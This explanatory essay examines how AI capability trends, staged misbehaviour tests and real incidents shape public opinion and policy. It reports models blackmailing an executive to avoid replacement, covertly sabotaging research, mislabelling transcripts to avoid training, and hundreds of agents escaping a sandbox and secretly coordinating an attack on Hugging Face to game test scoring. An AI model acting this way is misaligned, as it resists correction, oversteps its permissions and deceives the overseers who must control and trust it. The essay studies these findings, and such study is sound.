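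Suppose an AI time horizon has just doubled from 13.5 to 27 hours in 3.6 months. Someone who expects it to gain another 13.5 hours every 3.6 months will predict 72 hours a year from now. If it keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach about 270 hours.

Experts can also underestimate AI progress. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes a recent example. Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. About a month later, METR estimated a new model's horizon at around 12 hours. The 27-hour horizon reported in November is close to her forecast, but it was measured on harder tasks, so it doesn't show that her forecast was right.

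Changing the graph's scale doesn't solve the problem. On an ordinary scale, early progress looks flat and the latest models rise steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the trend is a steady straight line. In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues tested both scales on Americans using graphs of COVID deaths. About 84% of those who saw the ordinary scale correctly answered a basic question about the growth in deaths, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one.

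In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought of the spread of COVID as roughly linear, and that telling them to avoid this mistake increased their support for social distancing. But those people knew what the virus did and could catch it that week. Someone who learns to extend METR's line correctly will expect much longer time horizons, but still needs a reason to think that longer horizons are dangerous. People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that exponential growth will continue indefinitely. Epidemics eventually slow down, and the AI trend could too.

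### How the graph does on the six tests

METR's graph measures progress in a unit that people can understand, and its trend survives reanalysis. It lacks the continuity of the ozone readings from Halley Bay, where scientists measured the same thing throughout. Although the graph shows progress well, it conveys danger poorly, because a rising line of software tasks has no equivalent of a hole in a shield. It can also mislead people who read "27 hours" as the time an AI can work alone.

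People agree that AI development causes the rise shown in capability trend graphs, but they disagree about whether rising capabilities will lead to catastrophe. Scientists had the opposite problem with the ozone hole in 1985, when they could see the damage but still had to prove what caused it.

Most people would see little personal threat in the graph. A programmer might worry about their job, but a nurse or a bus driver has little reason to care how long a software task takes.

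The graph has the best timing of any signal discussed so far. It has been rising in public since March 2025, before any AI catastrophe, and would be useful even if the catastrophe itself came without warning. But the time it gives people to act is shrinking. The horizon takes two years to grow from one hour to 11 hours if it doubles every seven months, but only a little over a year if it doubles every 3.6 months.

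The graph doesn't suggest a remedy, and a voter who finds it frightening has no product to give up, as people worried about the ozone hole could give up aerosol sprays. Thresholds could partly help by attaching a specific duty to a specific number, which would also give voters something definite to ask for.

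## Demonstrations of misbehaviour in tests

A staged demonstration of misbehaviour gives people an example of how a capable AI model could do harm, which a graph of AI capability does not. The most famous demonstration is a simple story in which an AI system finds out that an executive is about to shut it down and blackmails him.

### What a demonstration can show

A transcript of a model blackmailing someone in a test might support three different claims:

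1. The model *can* do this. One clear example is enough.
2. The model *tends* to do this. Researchers have to measure how often it happens across many situations that they didn't pick for producing the behaviour.
3. The model *would* do this in ordinary use. This also depends on how often ordinary use leads to such situations, and on whether the model acts the same way outside a test.

The rate at which a model misbehaves in a test may be a poor guide to how much harm it does in practice. Suppose people give a model a billion tasks a day, and one task in 100 million resembles an extreme test in which the model resorts to blackmail 96% of the time. The model would then attempt blackmail about ten times a day. If it also falsely reports that it has finished its work in 0.1% of all tasks, it makes a million false reports a day. Those false reports might do more damage than the blackmail, even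 though the 96% blackmail rate would get the headlines.

### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. It learned from the emails that a new executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. In the main version, researchers also gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that clashed with the company's new direction, but they did not tell it to blackmail anyone.

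The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. These are the blackmail rates for some of them:

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

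The models' rates differed a lot, and nine of the 16 were below 80% even in the main version. GPT-4.1's results suggest that its assigned goal mattered more than any tendency to preserve itself.

The controls are the best part of the study. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone, which is good evidence that those two factors caused the behaviour. Still, finding no blackmail in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be disastrous in ordinary use. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

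Anthropic's researchers stated the limits of their work plainly. They had closed off the model's other options so that it had to choose between failure and harm. They had also put the important clues close together, which may have nudged the model to use them, much as an audience expects a gun on stage to go off. They knew of no such case in real use and didn't expect the scenario to be common. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, said he had gone through "hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude, according to a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*

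The experiments therefore prove the first claim, support the second only for a narrow range of situations, and provide very little evidence about the third.

### How models released in 2026 behave

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of the blackmail scene, and of a related one about corporate espionage, using models from several companies. The models mostly refused.

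Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came mainly from pretraining, and that its later safety training had not discouraged it because nearly all of that training involved chat rather than agents. Training a model on good behaviour in scenarios much like the test cut its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Training on examples of good advice to users facing their own dilemmas worked equally well with far less data. That result is more reassuring because the advice looked nothing like the test.

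heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, a German news report, called the problem "now considered solved". That is too strong. Anthropic published the scenes, so developers can train against them, and *Narration-of-Thought* itself calls for harder, less public ones. Simon Willison, a software developer, also quotes Anthropic's admission that it withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 on a wider set of such scenes because the model so often said it was in a test.

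*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other failures by testing 14 models from six developers in new scenarios. Some models helped a company founder hide a payment from investors. Others mislabelled transcripts when accurate labels would have led to training they objected to. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a research project it had opposed. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes intervened openly without permission.

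Gemini was run only 20 times in that scene, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models, because they adjusted the scenes to provoke particular models.

These results show why a demonstration is a poor indicator. Someone who followed only the blackmail rate would have seen it fall from 96% to zero and concluded that the danger had gone, while researchers were finding different misbehaviour elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues want fixed, shared versions of their test scenarios, which would make results easier to compare. But developers could train against these versions too, unless someone kept them secret.

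### Are the scenes too contrived?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the fullest case against such tests. It compares them to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects caused great excitement until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that people who write elaborate stories about cornered AI systems may likewise be prompting the misbehaviour they find. A system that misbehaves in such a story may only be playing a role, which isn't evidence that it has harmful goals.

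They also argue that the cover story can make an ordinary result sound frightening. If researchers tell a model both to finish a task and to shut down, it may waver between the two, and the researchers can then report that it resisted shutdown. The same wavering would worry nobody if the conflicting instructions were about which dessert to choose.

Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the risk, but they want better experiments, with control conditions and a clear statement of what would count as evidence. The blackmail study had controls, so that complaint applies to it less than to some other studies. The complaint about realism is harder to answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes one tester who found that self-preservation seemed to depend on a single line in the model's instructions, though deleting the line didn't always stop the blackmail in the original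 scenario. If one line can matter that much, that is also a reason for concern, because businesses will often write careless instructions.

Defenders reply that a contrived test can still be informative. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a 2025 blog post, argues that such tests are meant to find which conditions produce a dangerous behaviour, not what a model usually does. It suggests measuring how long people take to provoke the behaviour, which would be a useful step from the first claim towards the second. The post also shows how results become exaggerated when repeated, because it says all the models had blackmail rates above 80%.

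#### The comparison with crash tests

Crash tests are contrived too, since few drivers steer straight into a concrete block at a set speed, and nobody thinks this makes them worthless. But engineers designed them after studying how people die in real crashes, and can check them against later ones. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, added a test in which only the front corner of the car hits the barrier, after finding that such crashes were killing and injuring people in cars with good ratings.

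Researchers based the blackmail scenario on an accident they feared. Nobody knew of an AI agent that had blackmailed anyone, so they had no accident records to check the scenario against. They also revised it until certain Claude models failed, whereas crash testers put every car through the same collision. Unlike a car, a model may also recognise that it is being tested.

It can be sensible to prepare for an accident that has never happened. Nuclear engineers do it for new reactor designs, though they have the kind of accepted theory that AI researchers still lack.

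A closer comparison is the penetration test, in which a company pays experts to attack its own computers. The experts keep trying until something works, and a single success matters because real attackers will search just as hard. The same reasoning justifies searching for failures that a criminal could exploit, as in the espionage scene, where models leaked secrets to an outsider without evidence of who had written to them. It justifies the blackmail scene less well, since nobody in an ordinary office tries hundreds of prompts to provoke a model into blackmail.

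Testers have begun to copy real incidents. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent called MJ Rathbun, which published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. They then wrote a test scenario based on the incident.

Cybersecurity tests have also affected real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. These incidents are better evidence for the third claim than tests set in a fictional office, but they are still imperfect because the models were doing hacking tasks without their usual safeguards and, in the first paper's four cases, had been told that they were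 in a simulation.

### What the press and officials did with the results

The blackmail story resembles *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. This gives the demonstration a bridging metaphor, as the ozone hole had. Summerfield and colleagues complain that press reports of such research often mention Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The resemblance makes the result memorable but easy to dismiss as fiction. Such stories may also have helped cause the behaviour. Anthropic's view, quoted by heise, is that the original cause was online text "portraying AI as evil and self-preserving".

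Some journalists reported the caveats. Fortune (2025), for example, noted that the researchers had limited the models' choices. Other accounts left out important details. In July 2026, *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) presented the 16-model study as if it had been disclosed within days of OpenAI's report that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face. The study was 13 months old and its victim was fictional, but a reader could easily have thought that both events were real attacks.

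An earlier example drew similar criticism. Many people heard that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the web browsing for the model.

*Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* cites critics who saw Anthropic's safety disclosures as "spin" to make its new model seem more powerful.

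California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. The law's drafters evidently knew about such tests and excluded them deliberately.

Officials have also seen demonstrations in person. In spring 2023 the biochemist Rocco Casagrande took a box of test tubes to a White House briefing. The tubes held ingredients for a possible pandemic pathogen, which a chatbot had helped him identify. That October President Biden signed an executive order that included measures on synthetic DNA. At the British government's AI summit a few days later, the research group Apollo showed a model making an illegal trade in a simulated stock market and lying about it. Neither event was an experiment, so nobody can tell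 how much the demonstrations changed officials' minds. Researchers could test this by showing some officials a live demonstration, giving others the same facts in writing, and comparing their decisions months later.

An experiment gives a rough idea of how ordinary readers might respond to such demonstrations. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a set of articles about catastrophic AI risk that included Anthropic's blackmail report. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The statistical evidence favoured a real change by about 147,000 to one for the first measure and 37 to one for the second. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question the blackmail report bears on most directly.

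Hou and colleagues measured these views straight after the reading, and this part of their analysis compared people's answers only with their own earlier ones. It also can't separate the effect of the blackmail report from that of the other articles. But the drop in confidence in safety testing is interesting because governments and companies rely on such tests to decide when a model is safe to release. A demonstration might make people both more worried about AI and less willing to trust the institutions that check it.

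### "A collective shrug"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, think the world has largely ignored these results. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall people arguing around 2010 that everyone would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the response "more or less, a collective shrug".

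They attribute this partly to the misbehaviour happening in a small share of runs, in contrived scenarios, where the models might have been role-playing. They also expect people to get used to such misbehaviour, so that slightly more determined or competent escape attempts won't be news.

Several responses suggest the reaction was more than a "shrug". Anthropic changed its safety training and says the processes it set up are now standard there. A researcher from the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote the 2026 follow-up, and others at the institute examined the field's methods in detail. California passed its law a month after Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their page.

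However, Yudkowsky and Soares had already anticipated the first of these. They complained that companies retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without working out what went wrong. Anthropic went further by testing two explanations and changing its methods accordingly, but it admits that it can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt frontier development, and by that standard every response to the demonstrations has been very small.

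Their prediction about old news has proved only partly right. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* covered the British incident for Scientific American, under a headline about AI agents going "rogue" again. Such stories were familiar enough by then for the headline to include "again", but this one still made the news, and this time the people affected were real.

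## Warning shots and what they would need to change policy

Many people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot" to change policy where staged tests have not. A warning shot is a real disaster, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people to prevent a worse one. It has real victims, so nobody can dismiss it as contrived. But some enormous disasters have led to little prevention, while some small ones have led to binding rules within weeks.

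### Where the term comes from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the term "warning shot" in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought people might not manage a response to misbehaving AI until they had a clear warning shot, and that if they were good at catching small failures, they might never get a medium-sized failure. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an online explainer, says the term entered AI safety writing with Christiano's piece. That is hard to confirm, because the phrase is ordinary English and others may have applied it to AI earlier.

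Writers disagree about how bad a warning shot has to be. The explainer counts any AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), even an attempted data-centre takeover that people stop in time. *Warning shot*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that makes later ones less likely by raising concern.

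Both definitions include the effect on people, so a disaster that nobody heeds doesn't count as a warning shot. To learn how often disasters change policy, you also have to count the ones that people ignored.

### Focusing events

Political scientists have a better-studied concept for this, the focusing event. In his 1998 article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Thomas Birkland examined how disasters push a problem onto the political agenda. He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, mostly to one area or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

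That last condition matters because it leaves officials and companies no time to agree on a reassuring account first. Many AI incidents would not meet it, because a developer may find the misbehaviour in its own logs and spend weeks deciding what to publish.

Birkland also found that similar shocks can have different effects depending on who is ready to use them. After American earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pressed Congress for safer buildings. No comparable group of experts campaigned after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

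### Eight criteria

In 2026, supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria that a warning shot would have to meet to produce an effective response:

- Likely: the event could plausibly happen.
- Timely: it happens while people can still prevent the worst.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: the harm arrives quickly enough for people to notice a change.
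- Unexpected: it goes beyond what people already thought plausible.
- Attributed: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash against AI development: people want less of it, and don't respond by asking for more.
- Ready response: a worked-out policy exists, and its advocates are in a position to push it.

Together, these conditions are hard to meet. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each of the first seven, given that it had met the ones before, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting all seven.

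The seventh criterion reflects the policy its proponents want. Someone who favours compulsory safety testing could count a warning shot as a success even if the public stayed enthusiastic about AI. But a halt seems to require some hostility to further development.

#### A pandemic that AI helped to cause

If a terrorist used an AI model to design a virus that killed millions, the event would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. Such an attack is also plausible, because AI models already let more people do dangerous work on pathogens, and safeguards against this are imperfect. It is less certain that governments could respond in time, because a severe pandemic could overwhelm them without slowing AI companies much.

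This case first fails on attribution. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and they don't know where the 1918 flu began. Even if they traced a virus to a laboratory, its genome might contain no sign that AI had helped.

The AI company's records might settle the question, but only if it had kept the conversations. Companies tend to keep conversations longer when safety filters flag them, but a filter that failed to stop the terrorist may also have failed to flag the chat. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful terrorist could split the work across several accounts, or use a freely downloadable model that nobody monitors.

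The pandemic would also fail to produce a backlash against AI development. Doctors would probably use AI to design vaccines, and companies would present the pandemic as a reason to build better models. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the companies saying that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could add that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

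#### An attack on infrastructure

An AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off water or electricity is likely, and people would certainly notice it. But hackers have attacked infrastructure for years without AI, and experts and films have long predicted worse, so such an attack would be unexpected only if it did unusual damage or if AI played a surprisingly large part.

The proponents of the criteria are almost certain that the next attack on infrastructure will involve AI. They think investigators could detect AI's involvement fairly easily in some cases, for instance from how fast the attackers produced code. But when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, investigators did not immediately confirm whether AI had contributed. People may assume AI was involved in every attack without seeing it as the cause of any particular one.

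The main problem is again that an AI-assisted attack may not cause a backlash against AI development. Defenders use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, so the obvious response is to buy more AI. If a hostile government were responsible, the public would be angry at that government. A backlash could still develop if attacks kept succeeding despite the new defences.

### COVID-19 and Colonial Pipeline

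COVID-19 is a test of whether a huge shock leads to prevention. For years before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that such work had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. By August 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding them, but there was almost no international coordination.

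The dispute over COVID-19's origin explains only part of governments' weak response. Mask stockpiles, sewage testing for new viruses and better air filters would help against any pandemic, whatever its origin, yet governments have done surprisingly little about them. They adopted a pandemic agreement at the World Health Organization in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, and left a disputed part on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later talks. By comparison, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the ozone hole paper was published.

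A much smaller outbreak had a greater effect in South Korea. In 2015 MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there, and the government struggled to test for it. The problem was clear and inexpensive to fix, so the government changed the law to let regulators approve new tests in an emergency. When COVID arrived, they approved a test within weeks, in February 2020.

In May 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States, and demanded a ransom. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and paid $4.4 million. Nobody died, but petrol stations ran dry as drivers rushed to fill their tanks. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 had cut power to about 230,000 people, yet it made little impression outside the security world. The outage lasted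 only hours, and the distance may also have made it easier for Americans to ignore.

Within three weeks of the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, and in July it required specific protections. It could move quickly because it already had legal authority over pipeline security, though until then it had chosen to rely on voluntary guidelines. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure in general to report serious attacks.

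The response to the Colonial Pipeline attack was fairly good, but the strictest new rules applied to pipelines, even though the attack had shown that infrastructure in general was vulnerable. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems, but it withdrew the requirement that October after several states and water industry groups sued. A similar response to an AI-assisted attack on a utility would protect that kind of utility without restricting AI development.

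*Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, also suggests that the amount of harm poorly predicts the policy response. In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Two years later Congress passed a law that led to ethics boards for research on people. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 led within 17 months to a law requiring double hulls on tankers. Congress had been debating oil-spill bills since the 1970s, so it already had drafts to work from.

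Lists like this can overstate how much disasters achieve. AI Impacts counts the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole's discovery, but governments adopted it two months before the discovery was published.

### Whether people need a picture of the danger first

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks AI safety advocates are wrong to wait for a disaster to persuade people for them. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she argues that an event works as a warning only on people who already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next.

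She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it concludes that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on a different one or stopped following the story. Some might debate whether the patients should have been on life support.

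Elmore's own example of a successful warning is ChatGPT, though millions of other people just found it useful or funny. She had studied what linguists and computer scientists thought it would take for a machine to use language, so when she saw one hold a conversation, she concluded that far more powerful AI would arrive in her lifetime. She left her job in another field and started campaigning.

Her argument is compatible with the criterion that a warning shot must be unexpected, because people can understand what an event would mean without expecting it soon. The ozone hole, for example, surprised people who already knew that CFCs might destroy ozone. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* made the related point that an alarm works by reminding people of fires, and most people have no memory of anything like a machine becoming far more intelligent than they are.

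Elmore's evidence is mostly her own experience and an imagined case, and her organisation does the kind of public persuasion she says is necessary. The earthquake and hurricane cases give her argument some independent support, although they show the value of organised experts more than that of an educated public.

#### Near misses

An incident that does little harm can also reassure people. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer quoted in a comment on Elmore's essay, pointed out that an AI weak enough to fail will look incompetent or even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill you. After a near miss, people can take the danger seriously or conclude that it was exaggerated because nothing bad happened. The Cold War had many nuclear near misses, and some people cite them as evidence that the world was never close to nuclear war.

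Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI capable of taking over would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system. The public would then have to infer the danger of powerful AI from the failures of a system that lacked the abilities that make powerful AI dangerous.

### Getting used to it

People can also become habituated and react less to each incident because it is only slightly worse than the last. Military robots are an example. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and in April Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Science fiction had taught people to fear armed robots, yet the press mostly covered these events as defence-industry news. Ukraine also presents the robots as a way to save soldiers' lives, which makes people want more of them.

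Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "Lemoine effect" for what happens when the most easily alarmed person raises a concern too early. Others reasonably dismiss it, and when the concern later becomes more serious, people remember it as something only cranks believe. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient.

A series of warnings is much less likely to change policy if people become habituated to them. If each of five incidents independently had a 20% chance of changing policy, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67%. If the chance started at 20% but halved after each ignored incident, the overall chance would be only 34%.

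The news may also reach people in different forms. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* attributes this to algorithms that show political groups different versions of reality. This weakens one of the main benefits of a sudden event, which is that people know everyone else has seen it too.

But repeated accidents don't always dull people's reactions. A second accident makes it harder to call the first a fluke, especially if the second is worse.

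### What sceptics said would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics how much an AI disaster would change their views. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptionally accurate record of predicting world events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

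For eight weeks the two groups read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's arguments. They looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

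AI safety writers have often cited one result, that even an escalating series of AI disasters killing very large numbers of people would raise the sceptics' estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%. That mixes up two questions. The 0.25% was their answer about a single warning shot. For two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people, they gave higher figures:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of the event | Sceptics' catastrophe estimate if it happens | Worried group's estimate if it happens |
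|---|---|---|---|
| One warning shot (10-minute forecast) | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| Escalating warning shots (10-minute forecast) | 0.20% | 0.32% | 37% |
| Escalating warning shots (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |

When the sceptics had about an hour to think, their estimate rose 13-fold, so the usual claim overstates how stubborn they were. In their last answer, after an hour's thought, the worried group expected to be less worried if the disasters happened, apparently because they thought society would respond.

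Rosenberg and colleagues explain that someone who starts at 0.10% can't consistently expect to change their mind by much. If you think there is a 10% chance that you will later believe the risk is above 1%, you should already believe that it is above 0.10%. In general, the estimate after an event can't exceed the starting estimate divided by the chance of the event. That limits the estimate to about 3.3% (0.10% ÷ 3%) after the single warning shot and 40% (0.10% ÷ 0.25%) after the escalating ones. These limits are rough because the medians come from different people, but the sceptics stayed far below both, so the need for consistency can't be the main reason they moved so little.

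Some skeptics of extinction risk from AI have argued that it would be extremely hard to kill every human being, and that people would introduce stronger protections once AI had done serious harm. A disaster with many deaths would show that AI was dangerous without showing that either belief was wrong. These arguments suggest that a better warning sign would be evidence against one of those beliefs.

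The study measured beliefs about extinction, not support for regulation. One participant in the sceptical camp thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. The study was also small, and its participants were unusually careful forecasters, who don't form opinions the way most voters do.

When asked about a wide range of events, both groups said they would learn the most from people like themselves changing their minds. The sceptics named other superforecasters, and the worried group named respected AI safety researchers. The students in the smoke-filled room similarly looked at one another to decide whether there was a fire. A disaster might therefore persuade more people indirectly, by first persuading someone they trust.

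### Preparing for an incident

Some people in AI safety think warning shots are now likely enough to deserve serious preparation. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model with unwanted goals might act early and clumsily before it lost the chance, rather than wait until it could win, as people often assumed in older arguments. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one is more likely to overestimate its abilities and fail in public. Several incidents in 2026 made this view look more reasonable.

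Advocates of preparation want to draft policies in advance and have asked officials to say beforehand which events would make them act. A written commitment would make it harder for officials to decide afterwards that an incident didn't count. The advocates also worry that people who plan around disasters may start to welcome them or exaggerate ambiguous ones. Elmore thinks it is callous to hope for a disaster, but she would do much of the same preparation.

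Governments may be able to do more about attribution than about any other criterion. Aviation has independent investigators with legal powers and recorders that survive a crash, all in place before an accident happens. An equivalent for AI would require companies to keep records long enough for investigators to use them, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy. Engineers traced the 1967 Apollo 1 fire to a probable wiring fault, and NASA learned from it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could learn from AI failures in the same way, because nobody can yet trace a model's misbehaviour to a cause inside it. Even so, investigators could often establish that an AI system was responsible without knowing why it acted as it did. Establishing this would have prevented much of the confusion in Elmore's imagined hospitals.

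## What the incidents and warnings of 2026 did to public opinion and policy

Two events in 2026 tested these expectations. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test and attacked another company. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI before and after both events, so their answers can be compared. The comparison is only rough, because the whole country saw the same news and there was no unaffected group.

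### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, reports in its newsletter *AISN #78* that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and OpenAI took several days to notice.

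OpenAI then let three outsiders work at its offices for six days. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had found one another on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

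Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They looked for other ways to get a passing score, which led to the attack. Early accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's, said the agents were trying to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. The agents took part even though they recognised the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

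The investigation covered only about a week of activity, and there was so much material that the investigators relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Hundreds of agents cooperated in secret against a real company, though their motive, cheating on a test, was fairly petty, and nothing in the report suggests that they were trying to take over anything. The blackmail tests could not have shown this kind of cooperation, because they involved one model reading one fictional mailbox. The objection that researchers had contrived the misbehaviour also did not apply, since OpenAI had been trying to prevent an escape.

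In the following weeks, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also hacked other companies and compromised data belonging to a customer of yet another company. At the Black Hat security conference, it described earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. The news led Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found that Claude models had broken into three organisations since April. One of the models had tried to access money without permission.

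### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on X on the night of 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, PBS News Hour reported the next day. He had worked on pretraining there, and before that at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". But Coxon was writing about the next few years, whereas Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. The estimate was also a personal judgement, without a calculation that others could check.

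By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged, and that chief executives of frontier companies added to it by calling for a slowdown.

### Opinion before July

YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April of that year, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. After complaints that earlier questions in the survey might have frightened people, YouGov changed the question order, removed the most alarming lead-in and surveyed a new sample, and again found that 46% were concerned.

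The second survey also asked about eight other ways humanity might end. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Before naming any cause, YouGov had asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned, a smaller share than for AI specifically. Naming a danger evidently raises the concern people report about it when asked.

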